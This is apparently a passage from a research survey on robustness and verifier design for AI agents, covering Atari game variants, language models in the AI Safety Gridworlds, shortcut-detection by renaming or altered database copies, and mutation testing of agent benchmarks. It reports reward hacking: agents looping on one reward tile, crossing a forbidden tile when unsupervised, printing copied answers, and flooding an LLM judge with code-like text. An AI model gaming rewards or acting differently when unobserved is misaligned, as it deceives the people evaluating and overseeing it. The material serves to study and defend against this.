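In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the DQN agent could no longer cross when the traffic stopped. IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network, held up best overall, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with human players. A few scores rose sharply, such as IMPALA's in a variation of Asterix, which went from 3,543 points to 240,218.

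For the human comparison, 160 people completed the study, and Blüml and colleagues kept the results of 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where two police cars chase the player at all times in the variation, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

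The human gains are less impressive than they look. The variation always came last, after half an hour of practice, and there were only eight or nine players per game. The measure of change also favours weak players:

change = (points above random play after − points above random play before) / points above random play before

Random play in Pong scores about −21. By this formula, the humans improved by 55%, from −15 to −12, and the DQN agent lost 86%. But the agent's score after its collapse, −15, was the same as the human average in the ordinary game. The human results are good evidence that a motionless opponent makes Pong no harder, but they don't show that these people had mastered the game.

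In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points for reaching her joey and for punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the journey safe but takes away the points for punching. Blüml and colleagues say that their agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue, which the original game's scoring rewards. If the designers wanted the rescue, that scoring is partly to blame for the agents' performance falling to almost nothing without the monkeys.

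Agents given the game as a set of objects did better than those given raw pixels. The most robust, SCoBots, choose their moves with decision trees based on the objects' properties. Their performance fell by about 20% overall and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. In Pong, two PPO agents that saw only the objects, with the background removed, went from winning by 18 and 19 points to winning by 12. The PPO agent that saw the full screen lost by 15 against the same opponent.

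### A visible reward beside a hidden score

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. The AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, also cover cases where the reward itself is wrong. They are nine small grid games, each with a visible reward that the agent trains on and a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wanted. In five of the games the two can differ, so reward hacking shows up as a gap between them. In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty comes from things like hazards or a changed layout.

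In the game Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile with a penalty of 30 points. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes. When the supervisor is away, the visible reward leaves out the penalty and the hidden score still includes it. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, lists the payoffs:

| Route | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
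|---|---|---|
| Across the tile | visible 17, hidden 17 | visible 47, hidden 17 |
| Around the tile | visible 41, hidden 41 | visible 41, hidden 41 |

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned all nine games into text for language models. They first tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without further training. The prompt gave the current grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but neither the goal nor the reward. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39. The other models had similar gaps, and Çağatan and Zhao describe this pattern as gaming the reward.

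The results are consistent with the models taking the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that always crosses the tile does not receive the visible penalty of 30 in half its episodes, so its average gap is 15. The four models had gaps between 13.5 and 17.1. Nobody had told them about the penalty, and there is no sign that they took advantage of the supervisor's absence.

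In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow instead. Its hidden score of 12.66 was still higher than its visible reward of 9.43, so by the benchmark's own measure this behavior gained it nothing. Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the models were confused about the task. Telling the standard Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, while the reasoning version reached 48.42 without being told. They conclude that the prompt was not the main problem, although naming the goal closed more than half the difference between the two models.

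An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a game that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, the reasoning version of Qwen3 did best because it misidentified the tile that interrupts the agent as an item to collect and walked into it.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games using GRPO. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth on one arrow. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Both had been well below zero before training, without such a gap.

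Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore: the models find a profitable habit at once and never try anything better. None of their remedies worked reliably:

- Larger models still learned the loop in Boat Race and still crossed the tile in Absent Supervisor.
- An algorithm that assigns credit to single steps, which they tried on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, gave the same results as GRPO.
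- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the habit in Absent Supervisor, and showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for randomness changed nothing in the games that had gone wrong, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

In Boat Race, though, exploration could raise the visible reward only slightly. The reasoning version of Qwen3, which did complete laps, earned a visible reward of only 24.07, barely more than the 22 available from one arrow. Since the reward gives a model almost no reason to prefer laps, correcting it seems more promising than exploring further.

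In Absent Supervisor, the largest model may have been learning to avoid the tile only when the supervisor was present. After training, its visible reward was about 40 and its hidden score about 25. An agent that always crosses the tile averages at most 32 visible and 17 hidden, so this model must sometimes have gone around. Given the payoffs in the table, its scores fit a model that always crossed when the supervisor was absent and went around in about two thirds of the episodes when it was present. The scores are approximate and the run stopped early, so the actual routes would need checking.

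Gallego tried a remedy that involves no training. After each round of play, a language model reviews what happened and writes itself new rules. When the review also included a one-bit warning for each dangerous step, Gemini 3 Flash went around the tile in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, with a median hidden score of 25. The warnings come from the hidden score, so the method needs someone who can already recognise a bad step.

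Claude got worse at Boat Race when it reviewed its play with the visible reward as its only feedback. Its median hidden score was −10, compared with 20 for a version that never reviewed its play, and its visible reward was also lower, at −5 compared with 10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but since the visible reward was lower too, the model's reviews had just led it to play badly.

### When a drop points to a shortcut

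Langosco and colleagues found a way to calculate how likely it is that a failing agent is still pursuing a goal. They compare how well its path fits an agent heading for some goal with how well it fits one following fixed reactions with no goal. In a small grid, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed. The calculation is impractical in larger worlds.

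A further change can identify the shortcut more precisely. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running right. In a maze, they trained another agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is unlikely for an agent that was merely confused, so it was mostly following colour.

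The Atari results are mainly scores, so the best evidence comes from comparing variations. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. Painting all the blocks red left the PPO agent's score about the same (391 before, 413 after), but painting the ball and paddle red cut it to 4. Unfamiliar colours alone therefore don't make this agent fail. It apparently needs the usual colours to find the ball or its own paddle, which is a weakness in perception that reveals little about its goal.

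The Space Invaders result looks more like brittleness. Moving the player's protective shields one pixel to the right reduced the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels reduced it to 475. It is hard to see how the shields' exact position could stand in for the task, so it seems more likely that the network is too sensitive to small shifts in the picture.

Pong lies somewhere in between. Blüml and colleagues disabled the specific shortcut they suspected, but the agents had also never seen an opponent freeze mid-rally. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the results, because IMPALA and the two agents that saw only objects still won. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by freezing the opponent at different heights and recording where the agent moves its own paddle. The agent's misses should shift with the height of the frozen paddle if it relies on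 the opponent, but not if the unfamiliar sight alone disrupts its play.

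## Scoring one answer in several altered copies of the task

In the game experiments, the agent had to play again after every change, so its score could drop because the change confused it or because it had relied on a shortcut. A reusable answer, such as a rule or a database query, avoids this problem because the experimenter can score it in altered copies of the task that the agent never sees. An answer that captures the task's structure works in every valid copy, while one that the agent copied, or that fit the original data by chance, is likely to fail in at least one.

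Researchers have used this idea since at least 2020 to grade systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual verifier runs the system's query on one database and compares the result with that of a reference query. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) points out that a wrong query can pass by luck. For example, if the question asks for everyone called Alice who is at least 34, a query that ignores age still returns the right people when the database has no Alice under 34.

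Zhong and colleagues generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout. They made about 94 slightly altered versions of each reference query and kept a small set of databases that distinguished the reference query from these versions. Checking a single database missed 5% of the altered versions, while the 1,000 databases caught more than 99%. A correct query gives the right result on every database, so the pass rate can overstate the share of correct queries but not understate it. Adding databases reduces the overstatement, but no program can eliminate it, because whether two queries always return the same result is undecidable in general.

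### Renaming the trains

The train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* need no new data, because the altered copy changes only names. In the smallest example, train0 pulls a red car and is eastbound, while train1 pulls a blue car and is westbound. The copy renames the trains t1 and t2 and keeps the colours and directions. The rule that a train pulling a red car is eastbound still works, but the list "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" fails because no train in the copy has either name.

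This method is called *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, and it has an exact criterion. A puzzle consists of background facts *B*, eastbound examples *E*⁺ and westbound examples *E*⁻. An answer *H* passes if *B* and *H* together imply that every train in *E*⁺ is eastbound and that no train in *E*⁻ is. Let Φ be a renaming that gives every train and car a new name of its own. Then *H* is a shortcut if

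*H* passes on (*B*, *E*⁺, *E*⁻) but fails on (Φ(*B*), Φ(*E*⁺), Φ(*E*⁻)).

The criterion also detects lists that look like general rules. For example, GPT-5 once answered that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. That answer only identifies particular trains by their cars.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, and each model answered every puzzle once. The table covers some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the real rules and the shortcuts, which is the score a verifier would report if it checked only the original labels.

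| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The label-checking verifier would have ranked GPT-5-nano first, well ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3% of these puzzles. It also accounted for about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

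The harder half of the benchmark had 458 shortcuts, compared with 40 in the easier half. Shortcuts also became more common as GPT-5-mini spent more effort on reasoning, rising from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* suggests that the extra computation may go toward exploiting the verifier instead of reasoning better. But by the accuracy figures, GPT-5-mini gained roughly three real rules for every additional shortcut between low and high effort, so most of the improvement came from real solutions.

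The paper attributes shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models it classes as trained without RLVR took any. This evidence is weaker because the paper presumes how OpenAI trained its models, and because two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B and Olmo-3.1 32B offer a closer comparison, since they had the same training setup but Olmo-3.1 32B had more RLVR. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000 puzzles, which is suggestive but small.

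A controlled training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded for labelling the original trains correctly, and the other had to pass the renamed puzzle to earn its reward. With the labels-only verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

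Each verifier was run only once, but both scores in a run come from the same answers, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, weak software tests did hardly any harm over 400 steps. A likely reason for the difference is that the train puzzle's prompt contains the correct labels, so a model that cannot find the rule can always copy them, whereas a buggy program has to pass particular tests despite its bugs.

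### Altered databases as a training reward

The train puzzles ask for a single answer, with no environment to explore. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that query a database over several turns before they submit an answer. The aim was to create practice tasks without paying people to write questions. A program chains random valid operations, such as filtering rows, joining tables or counting groups, and runs them on a real database. The agent receives the database and the final result, and must find a calculation that produces it.

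An agent could cheat by printing the result it was shown. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues run the agent's submitted calculation on hidden copies of the database, two for SQL tasks and three for Python tasks. Each copy omits 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows. Deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders, so no remaining row refers to a deleted one. For Python tasks, they also multiply each column of measurements by a random factor but leave identifiers unchanged. The correct result for each copy comes from rerunning the calculation that generated the task.

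The agent's reward depends on the copy in which it does worst:

reward = (1 + 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*t*_max)) × min over copies of *m*

*m* measures how closely the agent's result matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. For SQL it is the overlap between the two sets of rows, and for Python it requires an exact match. The first factor is a bonus for speed. In it, *t* is the number of turns the agent took and *t*_max is the limit, which is 16 turns for SQL and 48 for Python.

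Suppose the online shop has 40 orders, 10 of them refunded, and the hidden calculation counts the refunds. The agent sees the number 10. Each copy is missing 12 of the 40 orders. In copy A, three of the missing orders are refunded, and in copy B, none are.

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 10 | 7 | 10 | |
| Query that counts refunded orders | 10 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
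| The constant 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent submits the query after 4 of its 16 turns, its reward is (1 + 0.5 × 0.75) × 1 = 1.375. If it submits the constant, its reward is 0, however few turns it takes. Copy B happens to leave the correct result unchanged, so averaging over the copies instead of taking the minimum would have given the constant half credit.

Without the hidden copies, the constant would earn a higher reward than the query. An agent that printed 10 after a single turn would receive 1.47 because of the speed bonus. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent without the copies, it stopped querying the database and submitted only constants. Its accuracy on 208 practice tasks held back from training was 16.8%, below the untrained model's 28.1%. A model trained with the copies reached 46.1%.

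The overlap measure can still give partial credit for a copied answer. If the task is to list ten refunded orders and a copy keeps seven of them, printing the original ten still matches most of the correct list. Liu and colleagues say only that copying the result cannot earn the full reward. Partial credit may explain why a model that wrote only constants scored 16.8% rather than zero.

Scoring on the copies can also reject reasonable work. Ten might also be the number of orders above $500, and without a written question, the agent cannot know which calculation the program used. If it counts expensive orders, it has reproduced the result it was shown but will probably fail in the copies. This may be tolerable in practice tasks meant to make the agent explore, but it would be a false negative in an evaluation.

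Liu and colleagues used this training as a warm-up before ordinary training on annotated tasks. It raised average accuracy on six data-analysis benchmarks by 9.3 percentage points for a model with 9 billion parameters and 9.6 points for one with 4 billion. It also helped on most of seven benchmarks from other areas, including AppWorld. These gains compare the whole warm-up with no warm-up, so they do not isolate the contribution of the hidden copies, which the 16.8% and 46.1% figures measure.

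### What altered copies catch and miss

Both methods require the experimenter to know how the change should affect the correct answer. Renaming the trains works because their names carry no information, and deleting rows works because the program can rerun a correct calculation. Many tasks have neither a convenient symmetry nor a reference solution, so the experimenter cannot tell what the right result in the altered copy would be.

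Each kind of copy also exposes only some kinds of mistake. Renaming reveals only whether an answer depends on the names of particular objects. In the two-train puzzle, "a train is eastbound if it carries no blue car" passes under any renaming, whether or not it is the intended rule. A model could even list the eastbound trains, describing each by its unique combination of colours and car lengths, and the list would pass because renaming leaves those features unchanged. Detecting such a list would take new trains or a limit on the rule's length.

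Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, designed their copies to expose specific mistakes. They asked an agent how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, but its query counted orders. In the original database each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned full reward. In a hidden copy, two customers had placed five orders between them. The correct answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

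Some of the altered copies change the correct answer, for example by adding new customers, which catches an agent that copied the original result. Others keep the correct answer but add rows that a buggy query would count by mistake, such as a second order from an existing customer. Rai and colleagues graded several thousand prepared queries with one copy of each kind, chosen at random. To pass, a query had to give the correct answer on the original and both copies.

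| Queries | Accepted on the original alone | Accepted with two hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,814 with realistic bugs | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| 2,839 deliberate hacks | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| 2,847 correct | 100% | 100% |

The 1.9% figure is misleadingly low because the set of hacks included 1,302 queries that returned nothing and failed even on the original database. Another 1,302 printed the answer as a constant, and all of them failed on the altered copies. The remaining 235 selected the right rows by ID number, and 54 of these (23%) still passed because the copy had kept the same IDs.

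Most of the buggy queries that still passed were ones that the randomly chosen copy did not affect. The copies made no difference to one bug, which concerned customers without orders, and 40% of those queries passed both before and after. When Rai and colleagues chose copies that they knew would expose their planted bugs, the share of buggy queries accepted fell to 1.5%. They call this an optimistic bound, since nobody knows in advance which mistakes a real agent will make.

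A larger database catches honest mistakes well but does not catch the cheating. The 29.5% figure comes from databases with about 50 customers, where a question about one city or product may depend on only a few rows. With 150 customers in a single database, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, fewer than with the hidden copies. But every printed constant and every query based on IDs still passed, because the agent could read the same database the verifier used for grading.

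This problem also occurs outside prepared examples. Rai and colleagues took the queries that eight published systems had written for Spider, a widely used benchmark, and ran them on the extra databases from Zhong and colleagues. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries that passed on the original database failed on another. These figures are upper bounds because some failures came from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

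Adding hidden copies to the reward did not produce a better agent, however. Rai and colleagues trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters three times with the average over the copies as the reward and three times without the copies. Its accuracy on new questions was 8.4% with the copies and 11.7% without them. The difference varied too much between runs (−3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points) to show that the copies did harm. The two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of the model's attempts, so there was little for the copies to correct. In *EnvLunch*, by contrast, printing the result worked on every task.

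Another experiment by Rai and colleagues supports this explanation. They added a table of saved answers to each database and taught a model to read it occasionally. The saved answers were right in the original database and out of date in the copies. Training with either reward reduced use of the table from 16.9% of test attempts to about 2%. The table held answers to only half of the questions, and attempts that used it earned an average of 0.65 from the single-database reward, compared with 0.88 for other attempts. Training may therefore not reinforce a shortcut, even one the verifier accepts, if attempts without it earn a higher average reward.

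### When a copy is unfair to honest work

A carelessly altered copy can make a correct answer fail or a wrong one pass. Suppose a query averages the refunds in one small town, and deleting 30% of the rows removes all of those refunds. The correct query now returns nothing, and so do many incorrect ones. If two customers are tied for the highest spending, two correct queries for the biggest spender may return different people, and one of them may be marked wrong.

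Liu and colleagues keep a practice task only if its calculation gives a meaningful result in every copy and a different result in at least one. Rai and colleagues discard questions whose answer is empty or zero. They also check each reference query against a separately written program, and shuffle the rows to see whether the result changes, which exposes ties. These checks presumably help explain why none of their 2,847 correct queries failed on the copies. But those queries came from the same synthetic setup as the copies, and real questions are likely to be messier.

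Checks written by a language model need particular care. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write extra tests for software tasks whose original tests had accepted a wrong solution. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the known correct solution. Some asserted the opposite of what the software should do. Another language model had reviewed tests of this sort and approved many of them, so Rajan added a step that runs every new test on the correct solution first. The same step would suit altered copies, but a correct answer written very differently from the reference solution could still fail.

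### From answers to actions

A query reads the database without changing it, so a verifier can run it any number of times. A recorded refund is harder to reuse because the order it names may be the wrong one in an altered copy.

Replaying the same actions can give different results even in the original environment. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem because their simulated shop behaves identically every time. Real computer programs are less predictable, so *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, replays each successful sequence of actions several times and keeps only those that succeed every time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into replays of software-engineering tasks. Small amounts of random error reduced performance gradually, and averaging two replays recovered about half a percentage point. Averaging cannot correct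 an error that always shifts results in the same direction, such as a service that starts more slowly after every restart.

One way around the problem is to have the agent write a program that carries out the task, then run the program in the altered copies. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for routine office work. A language model turns an agent's actions into a program and revises it on variants of the task. Some variants change values in the request, such as a date or file name, and others change the starting state, such as by having a dialog box block the window. The researchers then freeze the program and run it three times on the original task, which was held out until then.

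The program succeeded in all three runs for 55.0% of 40 tasks with changed values and 60.0% of 35 tasks with changed starting states. Programs that read the values from the request worked much more often than ones that kept values from the practice variants. Keeping those values is the same fault as printing the constant 10. A failure is weaker evidence of a shortcut here than in *EnvLunch*, because a program may follow the right procedure and still break when a button has moved.

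Long tasks are also hard to turn into programs. On a benchmark where skilled people need more than an hour per task on average, the programs averaged 970 lines and succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks. An agent that decided each step as it went did so on 22.4%.

A robotics example is more encouraging. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent practise with a robot and write control programs, then tested the programs on scenes the agent had not practised on. The programs locate objects from camera and depth data each time they run, so they can handle a new layout. They beat the strongest earlier systems by an average of 37.4 percentage points over five simulated benchmarks. In trials with real robots, the agent sometimes asked a person to rearrange the objects so it could test its own program.

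If the answer is a simulation, the verifier can also change what happens inside it. In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), agents write programs that reconstruct physical events, such as a ball knocking a target over. To test whether the collision causes the movement, a checking agent copies the scene, turns off contact between the ball and the target, and runs it again. If the target still moves, the program scripted its motion. The checking agent first confirms that the change took effect, because otherwise a correct simulation would look scripted.

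If a task does not produce a reusable program, the experimenter has to run the agent again in each version of the task. Gupta does this with pairs of differently worded instructions that should lead to the same final state, such as the same booked meeting. Rerunning the agent loses the main advantage of scoring one fixed answer, because the agent may behave differently by chance.

Altering the environment allows tests in which no fixed habit succeeds in every version. *AGIBenchmark* includes 12 tasks in which the agent's first attempt to change something, such as making a booking, returns an unclear status. In one version the change has gone through and in the other it has not, so a careful agent checks before trying again. An agent that always assumes success leaves the task unfinished if the change did not go through, and an agent that always repeats the action risks a duplicate if it did.

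Fifteen models attempted both versions of each task. When the status was unclear but the change had gone through, they completed 67 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 when the status was clear. When the change had not gone through, they completed 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where an unclear status appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. A benchmark with only the favourable version would have missed this weakness almost completely. If success required completing both versions, as *EnvLunch*'s minimum does, the models could have succeeded on at most 14 of the 180 pairs.

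## Damaging correct work to see whether the verifier notices

A recorded refund has no meaning in another database, but an experimenter can damage it in its original database, for example by sending the payment a second time, and then run the verifier again. This is mutation testing with a correct run in place of the program and the verifier in place of the test suite.

### How the audit works

Abrich followed a procedure that, for the refund of order 1042, would have five steps:

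1. Reset the database, so that order 1042 is delivered and has no refund.
2. Replay a correct run and confirm that the verifier accepts it.
3. Reset the database again and replay the run with one planted error, such as a repeat of the call that sends the payment.
4. Use an end-state check to confirm that the error had its intended effect, which here means that the database holds two payments.
5. Call the verifier. If it accepts the run, this is a confirmed false positive.

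Without step 2, a broken verifier that rejects everything would seem to catch every error. Step 4 is necessary because a planted error may do no harm, for instance if the shop's payment service ignores repeated requests.

A planted error can violate either of two conditions. The *postcondition* is that the requested change happened, and an agent violates it by sending no payment or the wrong amount. The *frame condition* is that nothing else changed, and a second payment or an unrequested edit to the customer's address violates it. The name comes from the "frame problem", the difficulty of specifying everything an action should leave alone, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A developer writing a verifier can usually read the postcondition off the task's instruction. The frame condition covers everything else in the database, so it is easier to overlook part of it.

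### Extra changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

Abrich audited 48 AppWorld tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates) and 39 WorkArena tasks, in which agents fill in forms and order items in the business software ServiceNow. The table gives the verdicts on the damaged runs.

| Planted error | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 of 168 rejected | 84 of 93 rejected, 9 harmless |
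| Unrequested change | 9 of 48 rejected, 6 confirmed false positives, 33 unconfirmed | 0 of 36 rejected, 36 confirmed false positives |
| Correct run of a nearly identical task | 43 of 43 rejected | 75 of 75 rejected |

Both verifiers caught violations of the postcondition. The nine WorkArena runs that passed had left out a form field whose default was already the requested value, so the saved record was correct. The verifiers also rejected every correct run of a task that differed from the one they check in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

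All the confirmed false positives broke the frame condition. In one AppWorld task template, the agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the tests accepted the run in all three variants. The tests match requests to expected amounts by recipient, which merges the duplicate with the original, and they don't count the requests. In the other affected template, the run added the same song to a queue twice, and the tests again accepted all three variants.

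The repair added one line to each template, a *count assertion*, which requires exactly one new request per coworker who still owes money, or exactly the requested number of new songs. With this line, the tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. Abrich also tried the repaired tests on 13 runs by real agents that the original tests had accepted, and all 13 still passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for. Counting songs in the queue does not detect that, so the frame condition still has a gap after the repair.

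In the 33 unconfirmed runs, the repeated calls added no new writes. They did things like following an artist the user already followed, and were probably harmless. But AppWorld's counters record only the number of writes, not their contents, so Abrich leaves these runs unconfirmed instead of declaring the verifier right or wrong.

WorkArena includes a script in the web page that is meant to enforce the frame condition. The script sets a warning flag when a field outside the task changes, and the flag makes the verifier reject the run. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich filled in one extra field and called the verifier once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs, although the saved record contained the extra value every time.

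Some agent software calls the verifier after every action, so Abrich repeated the test that way with 12 extra fields. The verifier stopped all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. Among runs that filled the extra field last, it stopped the 4 with drop-down menus but gave full reward to the 8 with text fields or links to other records, probably because the page registers a typed change only after the user leaves the field. A repaired copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 damaged runs it graded and accepted the 12 correct ones.

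Audits can have bugs too. An earlier version of Abrich's program shared a settings object with the WorkArena verifier and overwrote the serial number that the verifier expected. Nine runs with the wrong serial number therefore passed, and Abrich counted them as confirmed false positives. The automatic checks all missed the mistake, but Abrich later found it by reading the code and withdrew the results.

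The 6 in 48 figure is not an estimate of how often AppWorld accepts runs with extra changes, because only 15 of the 48 repeated calls changed the write counts, and 6 in 15 would be just as defensible. Abrich also did not pick the templates at random and tried only one kind of extra change in AppWorld. The lack of false positives among the omissions partly reflects where Abrich looked for flaws. Still, a parallel study that Abrich cites found a similar pattern. In *Mutation Testing of Task-Scoped State Oracles in Software-Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Sun altered the final states of correct runs in three benchmarks. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all unrequested changes.

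Three published methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and they compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests. By their formulas, a run that sends a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct run. Training would therefore not teach an agent to send duplicates, but nor would it correct one that had picked up the habit from retrying after unclear responses.

### Agents that do nothing

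The simplest way to damage correct work is to remove all of it. An agent that does nothing, or only claims to have finished, should score zero on any task that requires a change. Abrich tested this with 48 AppWorld runs and 27 WorkArena runs in which the agent claimed success without writing anything, and with 39 WorkArena runs in which it didn't submit the form. The verifiers rejected all 114 runs.

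That is reassuring but unsurprising, because Abrich audited only tasks that require a change to the data. Idle agents are more likely to pass when the right response is to refuse. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, a careful agent and an idle one both leave the database unchanged, so a verifier that only compares databases passes both. Abrich cites an earlier audit by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which found that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, scored empty responses as successful on some tasks.

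A do-nothing baseline takes almost no effort to run, and it helps readers interpret a benchmark's scores. If an idle agent passed 20 of the shop's 200 tasks, a score of 10% would be no evidence of ability. Those 20 tasks could also require a specific reply, such as an explanation of why the customer is not eligible.

### Checking that correct work still passes

A verifier can catch every planted error by being too strict, so the audit also needs changes that leave the work correct. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier with both kinds of change. Gaia2 is a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone, with apps such as email, calendars and taxis. Its verifier compares each action that changes data with a reference sequence written by a person. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of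 an email, is equivalent.

Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the run valid or make it invalid, and checked that the verifier's verdict changed only when it should. For example, rewording an email would be harmless, but sending it to the wrong person would not. They note that such tests are quick to run but cover only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that the altered runs may not resemble anything a real agent would do.

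They therefore also hand-labelled 450 runs by real agents. The verifier's judgments matched these labels 98% of the time. It accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. For comparison, they gave a language model the criteria and all the agent's actions and asked it to judge each run on its own. Its judgments matched the labels 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the language model accepted roughly a third of the incorrect runs, while the full verifier accepted well under 1%.

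An early version of the verifier failed when Froger and colleagues used it as a reward in training. In Gaia2's search tasks, the only action that counts is the message with the final answer. The agent learned to send messages containing increasingly complex code-like text and no useful answer, which overwhelmed the judging model and earned the reward. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a general check on the style of the message, and they saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

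Gaia2's verifier requires the agent to call each data-changing tool exactly as often as the reference does, so it would reject AppWorld's duplicate payment request. It also rejects an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. Froger and colleagues count this as an advantage, because for safety it can matter whether the agent was right the first time. If only the calendar's final state matters, the rejection is a false negative. Rejecting an agent that sends the right message through a different messaging app is also a false negative, unless the task specified the app.

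*Fuzzing* is a related technique that feeds a program many generated inputs to find ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to RLVR verifiers before training. It runs a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one on the same generated answers, looks for answers that only the buggy one accepts, and then adds checks one at a time. A tool-call verifier that checked only for the required fields accepted 87.4% of the wrong calls. Checking the tool's name lowered this to 74.8%, checking the values lowered it to 37.4%, and three more format checks brought it to zero. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false positives from 83.3% to 23.3%, a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the rest.

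The bugs, the wrong answers and the repairs all came from the same study, so the final rates of zero are not surprising. The tests of tool calls and code also included no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. This happened with jsonschema, an existing tool, which accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it could not parse any of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* therefore recommends reporting a verifier's error rates together with the number of inputs it could parse.

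The study also compared two mathematics verifiers, one based on the algebra library SymPy and the more permissive math-verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. Of the 60 answers that were wrong by the study's standard, the SymPy verifier accepted none and math-verify accepted 10. The study presents this as a trade-off because the stricter verifier accepted 40% of all answers rather than 50%, but the additional answers it rejected were all wrong. A stricter verifier probably does reject some correct answers when honest answers come in more varied formats, but this comparison does not show that.

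### When the verifier is a language model

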